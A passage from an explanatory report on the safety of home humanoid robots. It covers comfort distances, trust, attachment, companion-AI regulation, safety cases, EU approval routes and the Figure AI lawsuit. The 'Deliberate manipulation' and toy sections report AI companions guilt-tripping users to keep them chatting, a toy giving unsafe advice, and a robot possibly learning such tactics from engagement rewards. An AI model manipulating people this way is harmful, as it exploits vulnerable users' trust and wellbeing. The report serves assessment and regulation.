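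Liu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Cobot Motion Planning Algorithm for Ensuring Human Safety Based on Behavioral Dynamics*, came closest to a formula like the one for contact force. A robot arm approached 41 volunteers at four speeds between 0.5 and 1.0 m/s and stopped 10, 30 or 50 cm away from the head, chest or abdomen. From the skin responses, they fitted an equation for the stress S that a movement causes at speed v and minimum distance d:

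S = z + a·d + b·v + c·d² + e·v² + f·d·v

The six constants differ for each of the three body parts. Path-planning software can use the result to keep stress down. However, S is a person's response divided by their own largest response in the experiment, so a value of 0.5 could mean mild surprise in one person and real fear in another. The equation can rank two movements, but it provides no threshold, comparable to the onset of pain, above which a designer could call a movement unacceptable. The volunteers were also mostly in their twenties.

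Another approach is to let people stop the robot themselves. In *CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2026), 41 people aged 18 to 44 sat in a chair while a 30 kg humanoid walked towards them at 0.4 m/s. They clicked a mouse to stop it at the closest distance they found comfortable. When the robot held its arms straight out, people stopped it 31 to 36 cm further away than when its arms hung down. But the outstretched hands reached 45 cm forward, so they still came 9 to 14 cm closer to the person than the torso did when the arms hung down.

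Gao and colleagues then calculated how close the robot could come before more than 20% of people would stop it. The distance ranged from 0.88 to 1.47 m, depending mainly on the position of its arms. In their example, the robot couldn't come as close as 1.10 m with its arms extended, but it could if it lowered them on the way.

A designer can program such a distance and test it, so acute discomfort comes closest to having a limit like the one for force. But the distance is based on comfort, and nobody has shown that crossing it does lasting harm. It was also measured with young adults and a robot 1.18 m tall. The home robot has to come closer than this every time it hands the woman a cup, so it should pause at that distance and continue only when she agrees. *SRL Proxemics* (2026) supports pausing there. People who wore robotic limbs reacted most strongly when the limbs entered the space near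 the body, and less while the limbs did their task.

Signals from the body are easy to misread while a robot is physically helping someone. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance by a Humanoid Robot* (Leven, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), 24 healthy adults aged 68 to 88 walked beside a wheeled robot that an experimenter steered. The average heart rate of 14 of them was 78.3 beats per minute before the walks and 79.0 during the session with the robot, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

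Skin responses were stronger when people rested a forearm on the robot's arm than when they walked without contact, although the difference was significant against only one of two baselines. But people gave forearm contact the best overall rating, 8.9 out of 10, and nobody reported feeling tense. An assessor using only the skin sensor might have rejected the arrangement that people liked best.

Effort can cause similar confusion. In *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms*, skin conductance rose steadily as people worked, whatever the robot did, so the researchers relied on heart rate. But a frail woman's heart rate would also rise from the effort of getting out of a chair. Asking her how she feels and watching whether she avoids the robot would be more useful.

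Almost all of this evidence covers minutes or hours. The studies that Bassi and colleagues reviewed had 1,031 participants, of whom only 61 were identifiably workers. Two studies took place in real workplaces, and none measured depression. Designers also can't assume that people get used to a robot. In *Integrating Perceptions*, one group's index of how safe they felt fell from 0.88 to 0.83 between two trials. It is still unknown whether years of small frights damage people's health.

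### Misplaced trust

In a 2016 experiment at Georgia Tech, an alarm sounded in a smoky corridor and a robot offered to guide people out. All 26 participants followed it, although half of them had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. People can evidently trust a robot even when they have good evidence that it is unreliable.

A human shape may make this worse. In the IEEE study group's survey, which drew 50 responses, the most common view was that people overestimate what humanoids can do. Prather and Keller report that people overestimate how well a robot moves, how much it notices and how safe it is to stand near. They recommend that a robot's appearance match its abilities. If the home robot's hand looks strong, it should be able to hold someone up.

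Questionnaires are a poor way to measure misplaced trust, because a high score may be justified. The older adults who walked with Leven and colleagues' robot rated their trust in it at an average of 4.2 to 4.8 out of 5, depending on the type of contact. A person with a remote control kept that robot safe, so the scores are little evidence of whether the same people would trust an autonomous robot too much.

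The better test compares what people do with what the robot can do. A force sensor in the home robot's arm could record how often the woman leans on it before it has locked. The rate could become clear within weeks, and the manufacturer could set a target, such as fewer than one early lean in every 1,000 leans. The target would concern her behaviour, which the robot only partly controls, but the designer can make it harder for her to lean too early, for instance by keeping the arm folded until it can take her weight.

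### Attachment and dependence

Companion robots can help older people. In a 2013 New Zealand trial, 40 care-home residents either joined sessions with Paro, a robotic baby seal that responds to touch, or took part in ordinary activities. Over 12 weeks, loneliness fell in the Paro group compared with the others.

A larger Australian trial in 2017 gave a more mixed result. It assigned 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes to Paro, the same seal with its electronics switched off, or usual care. Residents in the two seal groups spent 15 minutes with a seal three times a week for ten weeks. Residents engaged more with the working robot than with the switched-off one. In researchers' ratings of video recordings, those with the working robot also showed more pleasure and less agitation than those receiving usual care, but did no better than those with the switched-off seal. A standard questionnaire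 on agitation found no difference between the three groups. A soft object and some regular attention may therefore account for much of the benefit.

Claims without a comparison group need more caution. In 2023 New York State's agency for older people announced a 95% reduction in loneliness among users of ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot. The figure came from the users' own reports, and nobody knows how they would have felt without the device.

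The seal trials are also a poor guide to dependence, because staff brought Paro out only for short sessions and Paro can't hold a conversation. The home robot is there all day, and the woman needs its help to stand up.

The best experimental evidence on the effects of conversation comes from chatbots. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week randomised trial with 981 adults, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Voice at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users.

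On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they socialised slightly less with other people. Those who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't show how a month without one would have compared.

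Some of this probably carries over to the home robot, which may use a similar language model and also talks aloud. The size of the effect doesn't carry over, because participants used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average, and an hour of daily conversation with the robot would be about twelve times as much. The robot also touches the woman, and she can't put it away like a phone. These differences could strengthen her attachment. Unlike a chatbot, though, the robot can steady her on the way to the front door, which could help her see more people.

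Visiting grandchildren will talk to the robot too. In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG reported on tests of toys with AI chatbots. One teddy bear told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual topics in detail. Some toys expressed dismay when testers wanted to stop playing.

In 2026, researchers at the University of Cambridge published observations of young children playing with a soft toy that holds conversations. The toy sometimes misread feelings. When a child said "I love you", it replied with a reminder to follow its guidelines. The researchers found faults in how the toy responded, but they did not follow the children for long enough to show how such toys affect friendships or development.

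It makes more sense to track an outcome, such as how often the woman sees or phones people, than to limit the home robot to an hour of conversation a day. That limit would be arbitrary, because the same hour might replace an hour of television for one person and a visit from a friend for another. But if the robot does the tracking, the manufacturer learns whom she calls and when. An occasional conversation with a carer or doctor would give the company less information about her and would probably give a better picture of how she is.

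### Deliberate manipulation

Researchers at Harvard Business School studied 1,200 farewells in six popular AI companion apps in 2025. In more than a third of them, the app tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies increased people's activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

Touch might give a robot additional influence. *Tactile interaction with a robot leads to increased risk-taking* (2022) measured stress as well as the effect in its title. A stress index based on heartbeat averaged 0.47 with gentle touch, 0.66 with a robot but no touch and 0.69 with no robot. The statistics correspond to only 13 people, but *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) found a similar calming effect in a larger group. Calming an anxious woman with a hand on her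 arm could be good care, but it would be manipulation to do it just before asking her to buy a more expensive subscription.

An assessor can test a robot for manipulation before any harm appears. They can say goodbye to it a hundred times, try to cancel the subscription, and record what the robot says. They can also ask what the company rewarded when it trained the model. If the company rewarded longer conversations, the robot may have learned to make people feel guilty about leaving, even though nobody planned it.

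A designer can set strict limits on the robot's behavior, such as requiring it to accept a goodbye the first time and forbidding it to discuss payments while it is holding someone. These rules are easier to test than any limit on users' loneliness, although a test would miss tactics that the robot uses only after months of conversation.

### Scoring three hazards in the home

The table applies the usual questions about severity and probability to three events in the worked case.

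| Event | Severity | Probability | Design measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| She trusts the robot to catch her when it can't | Can be estimated: a broken hip | Can be estimated from trials and sensor records | Keep the arm folded until it can take her weight |
| She stops calling her family | Ranges from a quieter week to depression | Unknown without a long comparison with similar people | Offer to place calls, and never discourage them |
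| She grieves when the service ends | Ranges from a few sad days to lasting illness | The company can estimate the chance of closure, but not of lasting grief | Give long notice, and keep basic functions working without the company's servers |

Misplaced trust is the easiest to calculate, because it leads to a physical injury. Suppose she stands up ten times a day. Once in 100 times she leans on the arm without checking it, once in ten of those times it isn't ready, and one in 20 of the resulting stumbles ends in a fall:

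3,650 × 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/20 ≈ 0.18 falls a year

That would be about 1,800 falls a year in 10,000 homes. The fractions are invented, but the manufacturer could measure each of them.

The same calculation shows how a more reliable robot can cause more accidents. Suppose an update halves the chance that the arm isn't ready, to one in 20, and the woman notices the improvement and leans without checking three times as often. The number of falls then rises by half. An assessor who measures only the robot's reliability would conclude that the update had made the robot safer.

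The lost phone calls are much harder to assess. An older person may call less because of deafness, illness or the death of a friend, so a drop in calls doesn't show that the robot is responsible. Suppose 10% of older people become isolated in a year without a robot, and 13% of similar people do with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need to follow about 1,800 people in each group for a year. In a fleet of 10,000, the difference would mean 300 more isolated people.

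A manufacturer can hardly run a trial of that size before selling its first robots. It also can't choose a performance level for this hazard, because no known safety function reliably prevents loneliness. The honest entry for probability is "unknown", with a plan for finding out, because a guess such as "low" would look like a result.

The end of a companion robot's service has already caused grief. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and warned that Moxie, its $799 companion robot for children, would stop working because it depended on online servers. Parents described how upset their children were. The company later released software that let owners with some technical skill keep their robots running.

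If a robot maker has a 5% chance of closing each year, it has about a 23% chance of closing within five years. This is an ordinary business risk, and it would affect every customer at once. The severity of the harm depends on the person and on what else she has lost. If the service ended, the woman would also lose the arm she uses to stand up, so the manufacturer should fund a notice period in advance and help her arrange a replacement.

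### Rules on AI companions and toys

In the United States, the most specific rules come from states. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, also requires a procedure for handling suicidal thoughts. Operators there must tell users that a companion is AI if a reasonable person could think it was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the companion must also suggest a break at least every three hours.

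The Californian law exempts simple voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship with the user. A home robot that chats with the same woman every day would probably not be exempt. However, reminders that it isn't human would do little for her, since she can see that it's a machine. The reminders address deception, but she could know exactly what the robot is and still stop phoning her friends.

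American toy safety rules concentrate on physical dangers. Federal privacy law requires companies to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data online from children under 13, including through connected toys. This law protects recordings of a child's voice but doesn't cover whether a toy may plead with the child to keep playing.

China has proposed regulating the user's relationship with the AI more directly. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality. Providers would have to intervene when users show signs of dependence, and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The draft would forbid services that imitate an older user's relatives. It would also require providers to give notice before closing a service, which addresses the grief in the worked case. Such drafts often change, so manufacturers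 need to check the final text.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that uses purposefully manipulative techniques, or exploits weaknesses due to age or disability, in ways that distort someone's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover a robot that frightens an older woman into renewing her subscription. It would be harder to apply to a robot whose friendly conversation gradually replaces her friends, because each conversation may be harmless on its own.

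The EU's new toy safety regulation, which applies from August 2030, requires toys to be safe for children's mental health and cognitive development as well as their bodies. Manufacturers must assess the risks to all three before selling a toy. A home robot for an older woman isn't a toy, so the regulation wouldn't cover it even if her grandchildren often played with it.

### Whether robot standards should cover the mind

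Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, wants binding rules on how domestic robots and people affect each other. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that safety depends on both the robot and the person, because each changes what the other does. The revision of ISO 13482, the standard for care robots, recognises hazards such as unpredictable behaviour, but Lee objects that it has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for hazards that arise from the relationship.

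The woman who leans more heavily on an improved robot illustrates his point, because neither she nor the robot is faulty on its own. Lee also asks whose way of walking and whose idea of acceptable risk a standard treats as normal. He notes that older adults, often the intended users, aren't systematically represented in the groups that write it. His argument is mainly about unsafe interaction, and he doesn't discuss loneliness or grief, so it supports rules on misplaced trust more directly than rules on attachment.

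The IEEE study group includes emotional harm more explicitly. Prather and Keller warn of emotional dependence in care work and call for standards that cover both physical and psychosocial safety (the psychological and social effects of being around a robot). When the group asked people about safety without mentioning psychology, most answers were about physical harm. The group saw this as a blind spot that needs deliberate attention, although it still ranks physical safety first.

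In the group's own interviews, twelve people without an engineering background said they wanted empathy, eye contact and real rapport from humanoids. These features could make a robot less frightening, but they could also increase misplaced trust and attachment. A standard that simply rewarded "psychological safety" might encourage manufacturers to build the robot that the woman finds hardest to give up.

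There are also good reasons to keep some of these effects out of product certification. A robot that comforts one widow may isolate another. A test laboratory examines a product for weeks, but dependence may take a year to develop, and an update can change how the robot converses before then. A committee of engineers is poorly placed to decide how much time an adult may spend each day talking to a machine, and an overly cautious committee could deny lonely people something that helps them. Consumer law can deal with unfair subscriptions, child-protection law can set stricter rules for toys, and a doctor can recognise depression in a particular patient.

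These objections are convincing against a numerical limit on attachment. They are a weaker reason to leave the mind out of robot standards altogether, because several causes of harm are product features that a laboratory can test. Without deciding how lonely a user may be, a standards committee could require a robot to signal clearly when its arm is ready, accept the user's first goodbye, keep its basic functions after the service ends, and let the user change its approach distance.

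Her isolation would still need attention from someone who knows her. The manufacturer can supply information and must fix the robot if its conversation discourages her from seeing people. But a company that earns money from her subscription shouldn't be the only one to judge whether she depends too much on the robot.

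## Getting approval to put the robot into use

By this point the home robot's manufacturer has a list of hazards, protective measures and many test reports. Someone at the manufacturer, an outside testing body or a public authority must now decide whether the robot may go into the woman's home. The approver needs to see why the robot should be safe enough for a stated use, and where the reasoning could be wrong.

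### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with one overall claim, such as "this robot, running software version 4.2, is safe enough for an unsteady older adult to use on one floor of her home". The author then breaks this claim into smaller ones, usually one for each hazard. For every hazard, the approver should find a protective measure, a test of that measure and a statement of the residual risk.

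The wording of the overall claim determines what the safety case covers. For example, a case for operating on one floor doesn't cover stairs, and a case for version 4.2 doesn't automatically cover version 4.3.

Safety cases became standard in the British offshore oil industry after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators now have to explain to a regulator why their own installation is safe, not just check it against a list of required equipment. This approach suits new kinds of machine because nobody has written a complete list for them yet.

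The main weakness of a safety case is that its author usually wants the robot to be approved. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, given its long record. An approver should therefore look for evidence against each claim, and ask the manufacturer what result would have made it delay the robot.

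### A safety case for the home robot

The two-legged version would probably fail approval at the first serious hazard, falling on the woman. Protection against this needs performance level e, and nobody has established a failure rate for balance software of this kind. Suppose the manufacturer therefore replaces the legs with a wheeled base. The table shows part of the new safety case, with invented test results.

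| Hazard | Measure | Test and result | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea scalds her | Self-sealing mug; limit on the hand's tilt | Tip over 3,000 full mugs: no serious leak | Less than one serious leak in 1,000 tips; she may still spill an open mug |
| The robot topples onto her | Wheels, with side feet that extend before she leans on it | Pull sideways with 300 N at a height of 1 m: it stays upright | Her full weight falling sideways could still tip it |
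| The arm gives way as she stands | Brakes that lock the arm and wheels if the power fails | Cut the power 3,000 times with a 60 kg dummy leaning on the arm: no collapse | Less than one collapse in 1,000 power cuts |
| An intruder takes over the main computer | Separate safety controller that no network message can change | Give outside testers full control of the main computer: they can't exceed any limit | An intruder could still make the robot hide her walking stick |
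| The robot does something harmful that nobody listed | Checks on each instruction and each plan | Three-month trial in 100 homes: no injuries | Up to 1,200 injuries a year in 10,000 homes |
| She withdraws from her friends | The robot accepts her first goodbye and offers to place calls | Say goodbye 100 times: it always accepts | Unknown |

When n attempts at a test produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. So 3,000 power cuts without a collapse support a claim that the robot collapses in fewer than one in 1,000 power cuts.

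The same rule exposes the weakest link, which is the fifth row. At 2,000 active hours a year, 100 robots accumulate 50,000 hours in three months:

3 ÷ 50,000 hours × 20 million fleet hours a year = 1,200 injuries a year

This is an upper limit, and the real number could be close to zero. The trial is too small to distinguish a very safe robot from one that injures more than a thousand people a year.

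The manufacturer could start with only 200 homes, which would lower the upper limit to 24 injuries a year. But the woman's own risk would stay the same, because the rate per robot wouldn't change. To protect her, the manufacturer has to add safeguards, such as having a carer present at first, or reduce what the robot is allowed to do.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation is another reason to shorten the list of tasks. For machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, the control system must not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space". A robot that attempts anything the woman asks for hardly has a defined task. The manufacturer could define four tasks (fetching, carrying, steadying and talking) and make the robot decline everything else. The fifth row would then cover only the harmful ways of doing those four tasks, which a trial can examine much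 more thoroughly.

The last row shouldn't stop approval by itself. A reasonable condition is that the manufacturer pays for someone independent to follow the first users.

### Standards for factories and homes

An approver doesn't want to invent every test, so the next step is to look for a standard that fits. The table shows the state of these standards in late 2026.

| Standard | What it covers | Status | Does it cover a humanoid in a home? |
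|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and the cells around them | Published | No |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal and commercial use | 2014 edition; the revision was a final draft in June 2026 | Yes, in principle |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively | Committee draft, planned for 2028 | No |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Working draft | Too early to use |
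| ANSI/A3 R15.08 Part 3 | Duties of companies that use industrial mobile robots | Published in September 2026 | No |

ISO 13482 is the only published standard in the table that could cover the home robot. ISO's catalogue entry for the standard's revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, describes a draft in the approval phase that includes conditions for physical contact and more on functional safety. The testing company Intertek already refers to an updated "EN ISO 13482:2026" in a webinar announcement, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. This suggests that the new edition has been published or soon will be, but doesn't confirm it. The manufacturer should check with ISO before naming an edition in its safety case.

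The most relevant work on falling is ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which covers legged, wheeled and other self-balancing machines, but only in industrial environments. According to the original proposal, published by BSI, the British standards body, the committee started it because ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of a robot that moves around and ISO 13482 doesn't deal with industrial settings.

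Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, describes humanoids as on the border between the industrial and service standards. In ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, she says more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on ISO 25785-1 and hope to publish it around May 2028. The group chose to define the robots by their stability because experts couldn't agree on what a humanoid is. This is sensible, since whether a robot falls when its power fails matters more to a person nearby than how many arms it has.

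The home robot's manufacturer can borrow from the draft but shouldn't claim to comply with it. A factory can mark out an area where the robot might fall and train people to stay out of it. The woman has no such area, and she needs to be close to the robot when it steadies her.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, the entry for ISO 25874, rightly describes service robots as machines for use with people of any age or ability, but the standard is only a working draft.

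The newest American standard, R15.08 Part 3, sets out what users must do to operate industrial mobile robots safely day to day, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026). Those users are companies with trained staff, but the user in the worked case is an 80-year-old. The manufacturer therefore has to take over most of those duties or design the robot so that they aren't needed.

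The title of AI Frontiers' *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* overstates the problem, because a safety standard does cover home humanoids. But the committee that wrote the 2014 edition had simpler robots in mind, and Sárosi also found that key safety standards lag behind the technology.

### The route through European law

In the European Union, a CE mark on a machine means the manufacturer declares that it meets the legal requirements. Often nobody outside the company has checked that it does. Whether an outsider must check the home robot depends on a few definitions.

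The first question is whether the home robot counts as machinery. The law firm SKW Schwarz thinks humanoids generally do. But the Machinery Regulation's exclusion for household appliances might cover the home robot, which would then come under the rules for radio equipment instead. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) note that manufacturers may assess the safety of radio equipment themselves, without following harmonised standards (those the EU has officially recognised) or involving an outside body. If the exclusion applied, an 80 kg robot could enter a frail person's home without an outside assessment, which is compulsory for the vehicle lifts used in garages.

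Other laws would still apply. Osborne Clarke (2026), another law firm, counts five EU frameworks that affect consumer robots, covering general product safety, liability, cybersecurity, machinery and AI. A manufacturer would still need to settle the classification first, and a cautious one would follow the machinery rules anyway.

If the robot is machinery, the new regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Its Annex I lists the categories that need a special procedure, and humanoids aren't among them. The manufacturer of an unlisted machine carries out its own assessment.

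Outside assessment is compulsory for six categories, two of which involve machine learning. One is safety components that use machine learning to protect people and whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving". The other is machines with such systems built in, for which the outside body has to assess only the built-in system.

The outside body is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised for the purpose. The manufacturer can choose one of three procedures:

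- The notified body examines the design and a sample robot, and the manufacturer then makes sure that every robot matches it.
- The notified body approves and monitors the company's quality system, including its design process.
- The notified body checks each robot individually, which makes sense only for small numbers.

Suppose the home robot uses a laser scanner and a conventional safety controller to stop for people. No safety function uses machine learning, so the manufacturer can assess the robot without a notified body. If the manufacturer replaced the scanner with a neural network that detects people in camera images, it might need one.

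This gives companies a good reason to keep learned models out of safety functions. But it also means no outsider has to examine the vision-language-action model, even though that model determines whether the robot tidies away the woman's walking stick.

The "might" is necessary because the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, in which case a network whose weights stay fixed between updates would not need outside assessment. It could also cover any safety function whose behaviour comes from training.

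The broad reading fits the purpose of the list better. One reason to require outside assessment of a dangerous category is uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks, and a fixed network is almost as hard to analyse as one that is still learning. The list's wording, however, fits the narrow reading. The manufacturer should ask a notified body which reading applies before it finishes the design, because a late answer could mean replacing the sensor.

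A humanoid can pass existing checks. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported in September that AiMOGA, a business of the Chinese carmaker Chery, called its Mornine robot the first humanoid with EU certification for machinery safety, radio equipment and cybersecurity, and that the testing organisation TÜV Rheinland carried out the assessments. Mornine passed while the older machinery directive still applied, so the result is weak evidence that it would meet the new rules for machine learning. An approver who receives such a certificate should check which software version and use it covers.

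National authorities must make the company fix, withdraw or recall an approved machine that endangers people, even if it meets every requirement.

### How the AI Act now treats machinery

The EU's AI Act has its own requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Commentators disagree about whether machinery still has to meet them. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk organisation, reads the 2026 amendment as excluding machinery from the act's technical obligations. datalawgy writes in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that the rules for AI in robots and industrial machinery apply from 2 August 2028.

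The official text supports EUROGIP on the law and partly supports datalawgy on the date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes three changes:

1. It deletes machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists the products whose high-risk AI must meet the act's requirements directly.
2. It adds the Machinery Regulation to Section B. For products there, the act's rule for classifying high-risk systems still applies, along with a few other provisions, but the detailed requirements don't.
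3. It orders the European Commission to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

Machinery is therefore now permanently outside the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Similar obligations should arrive through a different law by August 2028. They must reflect the act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

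A home robot sold in spring 2027 would have to meet the Machinery Regulation without these additions. Manufacturers who want to prepare for them can use standards written for the AI Act. Until the EU recognises equivalent standards for machinery, following the AI Act standards counts as evidence that a robot meets the machinery rules on high-risk AI.

The new obligations may never apply to the home robot's learned controller. The European Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 set two conditions for AI in a product to count as high-risk. The AI must be a safety component or itself a product under one of the listed laws, and the product must fall under one of the stricter approval procedures.

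The learned controller probably meets the first condition, because a component counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone's health, whatever the manufacturer intended it for. In one of the draft's examples, AI installed to make a lift run efficiently is a safety component if it can close the doors on somebody. Harm to health includes psychological trauma that seriously affects a person's ability to do ordinary tasks.

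But if no safety function in the robot uses machine learning, the robot needs no stricter procedure and does not meet the second condition. Both laws would then leave assessment of the model to the manufacturer. This is probably the largest gap in the European route for a home humanoid, and moving machinery from one section to another did not create it.

Sidley's *The EU AI Act's Machinery Exemption* (2026) explains that the amendment also left the rules for medical devices unchanged. This could affect the home robot, because EU law classifies a product intended to compensate for a disability as a medical device. If the manufacturer advertises the robot as a treatment for poor balance, the robot may need medical approval and have to meet the AI Act's own requirements. Selling it as a household helper that also offers an arm would not necessarily avoid these obligations, since an authority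 can look at what the company says the arm is for.

### Safeguards and duplicate rules

Trade unions opposed the change. In an article in Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The confederation objects that workers must wait until August 2028 for AI-specific safeguards and that nobody knows how completely the Commission will transfer them. It argues that standards can help in the meantime but can't create protection that the law doesn't provide.

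Machinery would have waited just as long in Section A, because the same amendment postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 August 2028 for all products in Annex I. This weakens the complaint about the wait. The Machinery Regulation also already has some rules for AI. From January 2027, machines with self-evolving behaviour must be able to record data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems, and those data must be kept for a year. The forklift might then have a record, but it would be for national authorities, not the driver.

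The concern about the replacement requirements is more convincing. The AI Act's requirements were already law, whereas their replacements depend on what the Commission writes. If the Commission is late or leaves something out, workers will have lost protection because of the move. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, adds that the negotiations on the Machinery Regulation had already cut the number of categories requiring outside assessment from 25 to six. The federation has since extended its warning to humanoid robots at work.

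Industry argues that a manufacturer shouldn't have to prove the same thing twice. If a notified body has already assessed the function that stops a robot near people, a second assessment under the AI Act may add paperwork without making the stop more reliable. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) puts the saving for a typical small or medium-sized company at up to €600,000 in the first year. That figure is a maximum, not an average, and the trade association took it from a report by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, which have an interest in lighter rules.

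Duplicate requirements do create extra work, but the AI Act already allowed companies to combine its risk and quality management with their existing systems. The better argument for the move is that one set of requirements written for machines could be clearer than two, provided the new text is complete. VDMA, the German machine builders' association, wanted the transfer but warned that a halfway solution could be worse than leaving the act unchanged.

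VDMA also proposed narrowing the definition of a safety component to cover only functions the product can work without. A humanoid can't work without its balance software, so that software might have fallen outside this part of the definition. The final text doesn't include the restriction.

### The United States and China

The United States has no general approval procedure for robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration can act against an employer who exposes staff to a recognised hazard, and it often refers to voluntary standards such as R15.06. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall of a home robot, and companies must report serious product hazards to it. A robot may need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration if its manufacturer makes medical claims about it.

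A company can therefore sell a home humanoid without prior approval, but retailers and insurers may ask for certification to UL 3300. Intertek lists UL 3300 and ISO 13482 as North American requirements for service robots. Franklin told ZDNet Korea that standards aren't law, but that companies have little choice once customers or regulators demand certification.

In the EU, as in the United States, the manufacturer may be able to assess its own home robot, but it must still carry out a risk assessment, keep technical documentation and declare that the robot meets specific requirements. If someone is injured, an investigator can compare those documents with what happened. In the United States, the first outside examination of the robot might come after an injury.

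China is developing standards for humanoids as a category. Its industry ministry set up a committee for humanoid robots and embodied AI in late 2025, with members from leading robot companies. In early 2026 the committee published a framework that covers everything from components to applications, with safety and ethics as one of its six parts. This approach may produce humanoid standards faster than ISO can, and it plans for components and complete robots together. But a framework mostly lists standards that somebody still has to write, and many Chinese standards are voluntary. A standard from any country is useful for the home robot if it is finished and sets a limit and a test.

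### Who can stop a release

Much of the approval may happen inside the company, so it matters who there can refuse it. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that it dismissed him in September, days after what his lawyers call his "most direct and documented safety complaints", according to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025).

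Gruendel says he warned executives that the robots could fracture a human skull and gave Figure a detailed safety roadmap. The suit claims that in impact tests, the F.02 model produced more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that a malfunctioning robot allegedly cut a gash three-quarters of an inch deep in a steel refrigerator door, though other reports say a quarter of an inch. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) notes that investors had valued Figure at $39 billion two months before the suit.

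Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed the plaintiff for poor performance, according to Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls*. The lawsuit gives one side's account, so it doesn't establish that the robots were unsafe or that the company punished him for raising concerns.

Even if the force measurements are right, they show only that the robot is a hazard, not how likely it is to hurt someone. Many useful machines can break a skull. The approver needs to know what keeps this robot away from people's heads, how reliably it does so and who tested it. A good safety case would have a row for this hazard, so the dispute would be about evidence that both sides could examine.

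In any company, the person who judges the evidence usually works for the person who wants to sell the robot. EU law on medical devices addresses this problem by requiring manufacturers to have someone responsible for regulatory compliance, who must not suffer any disadvantage for doing the job properly. The Machinery Regulation doesn't create a comparable post.

The home robot's manufacturer could create one voluntarily. Suppose the launch is two weeks away, and the safety head thinks that a trial in 100 homes is too small. The company could have agreed on these rules beforehand:

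- The company sets the acceptable residual risk for each hazard before it sees the test results.
- No robot ships without the safety head's signature.
- Only the board can overrule a refusal, and it must give its reasons in writing.
- The refusal and the reasons go into the safety case, where a notified body or an investigator can read them.
- Only the board can dismiss the safety head.

Letting the board overrule the engineer's veto answers the usual objection to it, that a cautious engineer could block a useful product indefinitely. Delay can also cause harm, since the woman may fall while she waits for a robot that would have steadied her. The directors can still release the robot after a trial in 100 homes, but they have to sign a statement acknowledging that it could cause 1,200 injuries a year.

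## Checking the assessment against what happens in use

The home robot's approval is based on laboratory tests, a trial in 100 homes and several guesses. Once the robot is in use, its manufacturer can check all of these against what happens to the people who live with it. Records of injuries from other robots can also help, although nearly all come from workplaces and most involve factory arms.

### What the injury records count

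The US census of fatal work injuries had no separate code for robots, so researchers had to search its accident descriptions for words such as "robot". *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths this way, counting any death in which a robot played a part, including a fall from a height while repairing one. In 32 cases, the robot hit or crushed the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

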